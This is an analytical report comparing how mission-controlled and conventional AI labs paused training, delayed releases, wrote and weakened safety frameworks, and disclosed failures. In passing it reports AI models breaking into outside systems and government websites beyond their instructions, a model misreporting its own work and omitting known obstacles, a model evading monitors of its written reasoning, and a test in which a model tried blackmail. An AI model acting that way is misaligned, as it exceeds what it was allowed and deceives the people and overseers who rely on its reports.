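Labs can also be cautious before they have a model to release, by stopping training or tests. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company then paused a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to security work, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. This kind of training, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, is an important source of the skills that let models act by themselves. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

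Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. It said on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some riskier training environments for several weeks. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) adds that the company temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access.

OpenAI stopped again in late September, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company paused training of its most advanced models and promised to resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that it had resumed by 17 November, after cutting off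 the models' internet access.

The best-known training pauses of that summer were therefore at the two mission-controlled labs. Google and Meta had similar incidents, and Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. It is harder to establish whether Google, Meta or xAI also stopped any training. A lab inside a large company can interrupt an experiment for weeks without announcing it, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that they kept training.

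### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

Most of these decisions postponed a model or limited its use, but in September 2026 OpenAI cancelled a release. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the company had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But compared with its predecessor, it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and more likely to continue tasks without asking for permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even where this might be unsafe.

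These faults would have annoyed paying customers as well as safety researchers. Businesses don't want an assistant that misreports its own work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back, even if safety was the main reason. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale in the meantime.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months after it scrapped GPT-6.1. The new model still had some of the old faults. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. It was the first model OpenAI released externally that met the High threshold for AI self-improvement in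 the company's safety framework.

OpenAI compared GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra but not with each other, so it may well have made GPT-6.2 less dishonest than GPT-6.1. It evidently did not require a new model to be at least as honest as GPT-6 Astra in every respect. Cancelling GPT-6.1 was a real sacrifice, but it left OpenAI without a new flagship for weeks rather than for a whole generation of models.

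### Releases since October 2026

Anthropic announced further delays on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for the industry to slow down and says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. The essay announces three separate delays, which affect different stages of a model's life:

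- **General release.** Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. It set no end date.
- **Use inside the company.** It postponed the full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- **Training of the next model.** It moved pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, from November to January. This delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Amodei is not satisfied with progress on safety and security.

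Some press reports have confused the release pause with the training delay. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) applies the six weeks to the public release of a model, while Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* keeps the two apart. The distinction matters because a lab loses sales immediately when it pauses a release, whereas a late start to pretraining delays products that were still months away.

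Amodei calls six weeks substantial, because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic is using the time partly to make its weights harder to steal. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters, is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and wants to protect its algorithmic secrets in the same way. Better security reduces the risk that criminals or hostile states obtain a dangerous model. It also protects the company's most valuable property, so a lab with no public mission might accept a similar delay.

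Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This doesn't show that the delays cost the company nothing, since investors may have welcomed other things in the essay or been relieved. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) mentions weekend rumours that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, which the company had not confirmed and some experts doubted.

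Anthropic also began a smaller experiment in restricting its own use of new models. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, staff may not use that model for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Some critics want a much slower pace. Lifland (2026) welcomes the essay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. By that standard, none of the labs has been cautious, and the differences between them are minor.

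Anthropic's competitors kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). On 23 November, OpenAI followed GPT-6.2 Astra with a version of GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday conversation. Exame, summarising an Axios investigation, reports that employees of both OpenAI and Anthropic doubt whether some of their unreleased models can ever be sold. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company does not remove its risks, which is a good reason not to judge caution by public releases alone.

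### Are mission-controlled labs more cautious?

The table compares the main voluntary decisions. The costs are rough judgements, because labs rarely publish what a delay has cost them.

| Decision | Control at the time | Length | Likely commercial cost | Did a rival offer something comparable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, released in stages (2019) | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Nine months | Very low | No, though outsiders copied it |
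| Google's chatbots, unreleased (2020–23) | Alphabet | About three years | High in hindsight | Not until ChatGPT |
| First Claude, unreleased (2022–23) | Anthropic, before the trust | Up to a year | High in hindsight | Not until ChatGPT |
| Claude Mythos Preview, partners only (2026) | Anthropic, with a trust entitled to elect a board majority | Spring to June | Moderate | Apparently not |
| GPT-6 Astra, cyber functions restricted (2026) | OpenAI Foundation | No announced end | Low | Partly; Anthropic had similar capabilities |
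| GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelled (2026) | OpenAI Foundation | Replacement in under two months | Low to moderate | Yes |
| Gemini 4 Argon, partners first (2026) | Alphabet | 13 days | Low | Yes |
| Muse model, delayed (2026) | Zuckerberg | Unclear | Unclear | Probably |
| New Claude models, general release paused (2026) | Anthropic, with the trust and Founder LLC | No announced end | Rises with time | Yes |

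The 2026 decisions alone would suggest that mission-controlled labs are more cautious. These labs made four of the six decisions in the table, and the well-documented training pauses were also at OpenAI and Anthropic.

But the count leaves out how often each lab had a reason to hold something back. Suppose one lab trains four models that can break into computer networks and restricts two of them, while another trains one such model and releases it. The first lab has shown restraint twice and the second has not, but one decision is very little evidence of the second lab's policy. OpenAI and Anthropic have often had the most capable models, so they have had more occasions for restraint than Meta or xAI.

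A rival explanation is that labs of any form hold models back when those models are the most dangerous of their kind or when something has just gone wrong. Meta's record outside chatbots fits this explanation well. In June 2023 Meta announced Voicebox, which could imitate a person's voice from a recording of a few seconds, and decided not to publish it because of the risk of misuse. OpenAI made nearly the same decision in March 2024 about its own voice-copying system, Voice Engine. A founder-controlled lab and a mission-controlled one thus treated similar technology in similar ways and gave similar reasons. Meta also held back one size of Llama 2 in 2023 because it had not had enough time to test that model for dangerous behaviour.

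The dates in 2026 fit the pattern of labs becoming more cautious after incidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives the disclosure dates as 21 July for OpenAI, 30 July for Anthropic, 5 August for Meta and 18 September for Google. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their pauses in August, Zuckerberg spoke of the Muse delay in mid-September, and Google restricted Argon twelve days after its disclosure. Earlier, in January 2026, xAI similarly limited Grok's image editing after people had used it to make sexualised pictures of real women and regulators in several countries had begun to investigate.

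The sequence is suggestive, but there were so many incidents across the labs that summer that almost any decision would have come soon after one. Google's case also makes it unclear what labs were reacting to. Its models had broken into the three companies in May, and it disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal asked. If the incident itself had made Google more careful, the change should have shown earlier. Publicity may have mattered more, or Google may have restricted Argon because OpenAI had restricted Astra.

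Mythos Preview and Anthropic's decisions in November fit the explanation less easily. Anthropic restricted Mythos before the summer's disclosures, although the restriction still fits the idea that labs hold back the most dangerous model of its kind. Amodei says no safety or security incident prompted the pretraining delay, but Anthropic was under pressure at the time. Nolan reports that more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day of its listing, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab.

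A fairer test compares labs that had similar models at the same time. In 2022 Google and Anthropic held their chatbots back, while OpenAI, the only mission-controlled lab of the three, released one. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Google both initially limited access to their models' cyber capabilities, and OpenAI kept its restrictions longer. In November Anthropic paused general releases, but OpenAI and Google did not. The first comparison counts against the idea that mission control makes labs more cautious, and the second weakly supports it. In the third, mission control does not explain why OpenAI acted like Google rather than Anthropic.

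xAI adds little to these comparisons. It released Grok 4.6 in August 2026, in the middle of the other labs' pauses, but nothing comparable to the Hugging Face intrusion had come out about its models. Future of Life Institute found that xAI had no procedure connecting dangerous test results to decisions about release. That would make restraint less likely, but it is a finding about xAI's policies and does not show that the company released a model that another lab would have held back.

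The evidence of greater caution is stronger for Anthropic than for mission-controlled labs as a group, and even Anthropic's record is mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that the company sometimes does the right thing when it hurts in the near term and sometimes does not. Its pause on general releases is the most demanding case so far, because OpenAI and Google are selling strong alternatives and Anthropic loses more customers the longer it waits. If the pause continues well into 2027, it will probably be the most expensive voluntary delay any mission-controlled lab has accepted.

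## Do safety frameworks differ by legal form, and have they been kept?

Anthropic paused its general releases in November 2026, after it had dropped a promise in its safety framework that might once have forced it to do so. All five labs now have a safety framework, and most have at some time included a pause pledge, a promise to stop training or deployment if their safeguards fall short of a stated standard. A lab gives up nothing under a pause pledge until a model becomes dangerous enough to trigger it, and then it may have to give up a great deal. The history of these pledges is therefore a fair test of whether mission control helps a lab keep a promise that requires a large sacrifice.

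### Who published first?

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed on 18 December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, and Meta published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025. A week after Meta, xAI (2025) issued a draft that applied only to models not yet in development.

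The two mission-controlled labs published safety frameworks first, but governments strongly influenced when the others did. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of AI companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the Seoul summit. Meta published a week before the Paris summit, and xAI published a draft on the day the summit opened.

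Anthropic's early start on a safety policy is hard to credit to its trust, because in 2023 the trust could fill at most one of five board seats, and the founders' beliefs could easily explain both the policy and the trust. OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal control in December 2023, but it had just lost the dispute over its dismissal of Sam Altman.

### The current frameworks

The table compares the latest known versions. Where a detail comes from an earlier version, the cell gives that version.

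| Lab | Thresholds | Required safeguards | Who decides | Outside checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | Described in words, for example AI that doubles the pace of AI progress | Public safety goals and risk reports; stricter measures are recommendations to the whole industry | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (version 2.2) | External reviewers of risk reports, subject to the trust's approval |
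| OpenAI (Preparedness Framework, April 2025) | High and Critical levels for biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities | At High, before deployment; at Critical, during development too | Company leadership, with advice from a Safety Advisory Group; a board committee can reverse the decision | Security audits and outside tests of safeguards, but no audit of compliance |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.1, April 2026) | Critical levels, plus lower "tracked" levels in some areas | A safety case review before launch, and for some large internal deployments | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" (version 3.0) | Possible advice from experts; no promised audit (version 3.0) |
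| Meta (April 2026) | Deployment thresholds based on threat scenarios | Tests of a model with and without its safeguards | A leadership team (2025 version) | No mechanism for auditing the framework |
| xAI (June 2026) | Based on misuse, harmful tendencies and dual-use capabilities (December 2025 version) | Few specified (August 2025 version) | Unclear (August 2025 version) | Testers "may" receive unredacted documents (August 2025 version) |

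Legal form is most visible in the last two columns. The frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic give named roles to the bodies that represent their missions. Anthropic expanded its trust's role in version 3.2, which took effect in April 2026. The trustees can now request an external review of a risk report, must approve the choice of reviewers, and receive regular briefings. None of these powers lets them stop a release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can reverse a decision by management. However, management can also decide without the Safety Advisory Group, a power that the Future of Life Institute wants the company to remove. The institute could not identify any internal body at Google DeepMind that can halt a deployment independently of the executives.

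### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison. Researchers from the nonprofit SaferAI scored the published frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025, using 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria into four areas that each count for a quarter of the total. A company gets 0% on a criterion that its framework does not address and 100% for an exemplary treatment, and tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will".

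| Lab | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

The mission-controlled labs clearly score highest, but they earned only a third of the available marks. A company that adopted the best existing provision on each criterion would have scored 54%.

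Part of the lead is circular, because the study awards marks for legal form itself. One criterion is whether a body outside the board oversees decisions about risk. Anthropic scored 75% for the trust, which receives reports on models' capabilities and safeguards and has a right to be consulted on changes to the policy. Google DeepMind scored 10%, and the other three labs scored 0%.

This criterion has little effect on the totals. It makes up half of the oversight category, which is a fifth of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total, so it carries 2.5% of all the marks. The trust earned Anthropic about 1.9 percentage points, without which it would have come just behind OpenAI. The other half of the oversight category is for having a board risk committee, on which OpenAI scored 90%. Oversight as a whole accounts for only about 2.3 points of the 14.5-point gap between the average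 mission-controlled lab and the average of the other three. Most of the gap comes from fuller descriptions of safeguards, testing and reporting, which any company could write.

Some conventional companies did write good governance provisions. The South Korean internet company Naver scored 90% for its board committee, the same as OpenAI. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, scored higher than OpenAI on governance overall, though SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies further from the frontier may promise more because they face less pressure to act on their promises.

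These scores are out of date for most of the five labs. Anthropic has since issued versions 3.0 to 3.4, Google DeepMind has issued version 3.1, Meta has replaced its framework, and xAI has published two more versions. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework and added a second document in May 2026. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who had evidence up to 3 June 2026, still ranked the frameworks in nearly the same order: B- for Anthropic's, C+ for OpenAI's, C for Google DeepMind's, C- for Meta's and D for xAI's. The institute's own panel assigned these grades, but the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on SaferAI's evidence, so the grades aren't fully independent confirmation.

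### What happened to the pause pledges?

Anthropic made the best-known pledge. The company said in its original announcement, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, that its system implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state.

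Later versions contained a wider exception. If a rival crossed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", on the grounds that it would be adding little to the risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the company's unilateral pledge to pause. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic remains free, as any company is, to pause whenever it considers that appropriate.

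Firstpost reports that Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year, gives a fuller defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He objects to binding commitments that other developers do not share, and thinks some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. A reader replied in the essay's LessWrong discussion that the old policy had been presented as unconditional, and that making it depend on other companies was a massive change. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

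The critics have the stronger case, though they sometimes overstate it. The old policy's published text included an exception for rivals' behaviour, but it applied only if a rival had crossed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without proper safeguards. Under the new policy, it may be enough for a rival to be close behind.

OpenAI weakened its pledge earlier and less completely. Its 2023 framework barred it from deploying a model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards, and from developing one further if the risk remained above "high". In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. OpenAI reasoned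 that a rival's release can change the risks that OpenAI's safeguards are supposed to control.

The 2025 version still requires OpenAI to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that even at the High level it is very unclear how much assurance against misuse would suffice.

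Google DeepMind's pledge weakened with less discussion. Its 2024 framework said that if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, the lab would put further deployment or development "on hold" or take additional precautions. Stelling and colleagues gave version 3.0, from September 2025, a score of 10% for its policy on halting development, while the other four labs each got 50%. They also found that the new version allowed the lab to justify a deployment by comparing the added risk with what competitors had already released. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presents the revision as a sharper focus on the most severe threats, informed by experience with earlier versions, and does not mention pausing.

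In its 2025 framework, Meta said it would stop developing any model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce. But the rule covered only a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the listed disasters, so Meta could continue if a rival's model was equally dangerous. Meta replaced this framework in April 2026. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the replacement "significantly updated and more rigorous" and says that protections must keep pace with more capable models.

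The Future of Life Institute's reviewers disagree with Meta. They concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. Still, the wording of the documents supports the reviewers on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their case against Meta is harder to judge because their summary does not quote the words Meta changed.

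xAI is missing from the reviewers' list, but it had little to withdraw. Its August 2025 framework said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were material and unjustifiable. Stelling and colleagues gave this clause the same 50% as Anthropic's pledge, which seems generous. They also compared the August version with the February draft and found that xAI had repeatedly changed "would" to "may". In February, for example, it had promised to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, and in August it said that it might.

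Commitments weakened at all five labs, regardless of who elected their directors. This counts against the prediction that a lab whose investors cannot replace the board will be better at keeping promises that hurt it commercially. The prediction may overlook competition. A trust or foundation can protect managers from shareholders who want faster releases, but it cannot stop a rival from releasing a better model, and Anthropic gave competition as its reason for the change. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they would support a coordinated slowdown, as has Google DeepMind's chief executive. According to the Future of Life Institute, each of them would act only if other leading companies stopped at the same time under terms that outsiders could verify.

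Anthropic stands out for how openly it made the change. It publishes marked-up copies of most revisions and explained version 3.0 at length, while Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at Google DeepMind and xAI. Outsiders can use Anthropic's dated explanation to challenge the decision, although it does not restore the pledge.

### Were the promises kept while they lasted?

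Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety framework and reported several lapses in October 2024. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Few companies would disclose a three-day delay, but the review was internal, so outsiders can't tell whether it was complete.

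A change in May 2025 is more troubling. Anthropic's policy required stronger security for models above a certain capability level. On 14 May, the company narrowed that requirement to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with unusual access, and called the revision minor. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model launched under the stronger standard. At release, Anthropic complied only with the revised version of its policy.

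xAI has the weakest record. Its February 2025 draft promised an updated version within three months, and the update took more than six. In July it released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 also exceeded the cyber thresholds in the draft. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained them.

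OpenAI faced the hardest test in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in its unreleased Astra model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It then suspended some training and released Astra with restrictions in early September. The framework seems to have had some influence, since *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the possible Critical rating as one of two reasons for strengthening OpenAI's safeguards. The other was its models' break-in at Hugging Face, which might have led to a pause even without a framework. Whether OpenAI fully honoured the instruction to halt development depends on whether its new safeguards were adequate, and the framework leaves that judgement to OpenAI's leadership unless the board committee intervenes.

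### How much of the content is now law?

Until 2025, safety frameworks mostly reflected what labs were willing to promise. California's S.B. 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and to cover models they use only internally. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as one. In the European Union, companies can comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that specifies what a framework must contain and requires them to give it to the EU's AI Office.

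The EU code has visibly influenced OpenAI. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks. The code, published that July, lists four risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), written to show how its practices align with the code and California's law. Its risk tiers cover the same four risks, including manipulation. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework two months after the code appeared. xAI (2026) cites the code's safety chapter, the only chapter it signed. Meta refused to sign any of the code, though the AI Act still applies to the company.

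A lab's decision to publish a framework, or to include a particular risk, is thus weaker evidence about its character than it was in 2023. The voluntary parts are more informative, and at two labs they are fairly easy to find. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires, and Anthropic has kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside a compliance document it published in December 2025. The two mission-controlled labs are the ones that have separated their voluntary promises from their legal duties.

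The new laws may also discourage firm promises, because a lab that writes "we will pause" risks a fine if it carries on and can avoid that risk by writing "we may pause" instead. A $1 million fine is trivial next to the cost of delaying a frontier model, so it probably wasn't the deciding factor in any of the 2026 rewrites, but the accompanying lawsuit and publicity could matter more. The EU code, by contrast, requires signatories to judge whether a model's risks are acceptable before they proceed, and to act if they are not, which turns part of the old pause pledge into a duty. However, each company still defines acceptable risk for itself.

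## Which labs disclose more about their models and failures?

Outsiders can check whether a lab has followed its safety framework only if they know what its tests found and what went wrong afterwards. Publishing documents about a model mostly takes staff time, although the documents can also help competitors or people who want to sue. It is much more embarrassing for a lab to admit that its models broke into somebody else's computers, so if legal form makes labs more candid, the difference should be largest in how they disclose such incidents.

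### Late and missing system cards

A lab reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards in a system card, also called a model card. The card is most useful on the day of release, when customers and researchers are deciding how much to trust the model. In 2025, three of the five labs released an important model without one.

Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to subscribers on 25 March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published a short model card about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians later accused the company of breaking the promises it made at the Seoul summit. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card and said the model didn't need one because it was not at the frontier. xAI published the model card for Grok 4 on 20 August, six weeks after releasing the model.

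These labs were a subsidiary of a listed company, a nonprofit-controlled company and a founder-controlled one. OpenAI had the best excuse, since its reasoning models were more capable than GPT-4.1, but it also decided which models counted as frontier models. xAI could not have used that excuse, because Musk was calling Grok 4 the smartest AI in the world. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May with a system card of about 120 pages, which reported a test in which the model tried to blackmail a fictional engineer.

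California's S.B. 53 now also requires a transparency report with each new frontier model, so what a system card says has become better evidence of openness than whether it was published on time. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. These grades cover the quality of the tests as well as what the labs reported. The institute found that xAI had published no results on whether its models could automate AI research.

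Two labs have also made promises about what they leave out of their reports. In its 2026 framework, Meta says it will publish a report on each frontier model, explain why it released the model despite the remaining risks, and generally give a reason for anything it removes. It promises the report "in a timely manner" but sets no deadline. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when it heavily redacts a risk report on a highly capable model. The reviewer sees almost everything and assesses whether the redactions are justified. Anthropic's trustees must approve the reviewer, so this is one of the few places where legal form directly affects disclosure.

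### Two studies that score the labs

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their leading models. Of the questions, 34 cover what went into a model, such as training data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company handles problems. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct the record or disclose more, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

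*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines promises that 16 companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. The researchers divided eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company could therefore have kept a promise but received no credit because it had published nothing about it.

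| Lab | Transparency index (out of 100) | Index questions on risks and safeguards (out of 10) | White House commitments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 46 | 7 | 80.0% |
| Google | 41 | 3 | 76.7% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 7 | 83.3% |
| Meta | 31 | 1 | 66.7% |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | Did not sign |
| Average of all companies scored | 41 | 3.5 | 53.3% |

The study gives Meta's index score as 28 in one passage, but only 31 matches the published averages. The column on risks and safeguards adds the scores from two groups of five questions.

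The labs divide by legal form on the index's questions about risks and safeguards. Of the five labs, only Anthropic and OpenAI tested their models' risks before release and published the results at launch, and only they published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. The total scores do not divide the labs this way, because Google's score falls between Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

Both labs disclosed very little about how they had built their models, and neither scored more than three of the 34 points for data, computing and other inputs. Meta, which let people download its leading model at the time, disclosed more about these inputs, including the size of its training data and an estimate of the emissions from training. The mission-controlled labs were therefore more open than the others about danger, but not about their business in general.

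Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic had the same score on 85 of the 100 questions. On 52 of those, neither disclosed enough to earn the point. Anthropic disclosed nearly everything that OpenAI did and 13 things that OpenAI did not. The similarity could come equally well from their mission control or from their shared history.

Anthropic might have scored higher for transparency if it had submitted its own report. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that all nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 submitted their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025. The researchers compiled Anthropic's disclosures themselves, with help from an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI, Google and Meta submitted reports in 2025, and companies that prepared their own generally scored considerably higher.

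Legal form doesn't easily explain how the rankings changed from earlier editions. Of the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second-to-last in 2025. Throughout this period, Zuckerberg controlled Meta and a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. The index is an imperfect measure of change, because only nine of the 2025 questions were unchanged and many had become stricter. But every company faced the stricter questions, so they would not by themselves explain why these two fell behind the others.

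OpenAI's and Google's scores on the White House commitments differ by two questions out of 30. That gap is too small to mean much, because the two people scoring each company initially disagreed on about a quarter of the answers. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments. Anthropic received full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, although none of its models generated either.

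Meta scored lower partly because it releases its models openly. It received no points on the three questions about keeping model weights secure, which matter less to a company that publishes the weights of its best models. Without those questions, Meta's score would rise from 67% to 74%. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies credited with sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

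The two studies share two authors, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, and a similar method, so the second is not a fully independent check on the first. Both also depend on what companies choose to publish, and most publish little about what happens after people start using a model. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found that only 4% of the safety and reliability papers by five leading AI companies covered risks in actual use, such as misinformation, persuasion and medical errors. The transparency index treats Anthropic as a leader in publishing data on how people use its models. But Strauss and colleagues point out that the tool behind much of that data covered users of Anthropic's app and left out businesses that connect to its models directly.

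### Can employees speak?

When a lab publishes too little, employees may be the only people who can reveal a problem. The Future of Life Institute scored the labs' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on each of 29 criteria, taken mostly from international standards. The table shows the average score for each group of criteria.

| Lab | Ways to report | Protection from retaliation | Investigations | Checks on the system | AI safety provisions | Overall |
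| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 5.7 |
| Google | 6 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Google, a conventional listed group, matches the scores of the two mission-controlled labs, Anthropic and OpenAI. Unlike them, Google does not publish its policies, and much of its score depends on what it told the institute in a survey. The result suggests Google's rules are about as good as theirs, but outsiders can't easily check this.

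The five labs' whistleblowing policies have different gaps. Only Anthropic received credit for letting employees report anonymously and then correspond with the investigators. It scored 0 for providing a separate way to report senior executives, though its trustees seem well suited to receive such complaints. OpenAI and Google both scored 10 for this. Only OpenAI scored 10 for acknowledging reports within a week, but it scored 0 for protecting employees who take AI risks to outside safety bodies. All five labs scored 0 for monitoring whether a whistleblower suffered retaliation during the following year.

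Good rules are of limited use if employees have signed away their right to criticise the company. In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements. Employees who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not mention that the agreement existed. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause that allowed it. Within days, the company released most former employees from the agreements.

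OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company while it used these non-disparagement agreements, and a journalistic investigation, not the board, revealed them. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, and publicly gave up the clauses in July 2024. Neither lab's public mission prevented the practice.

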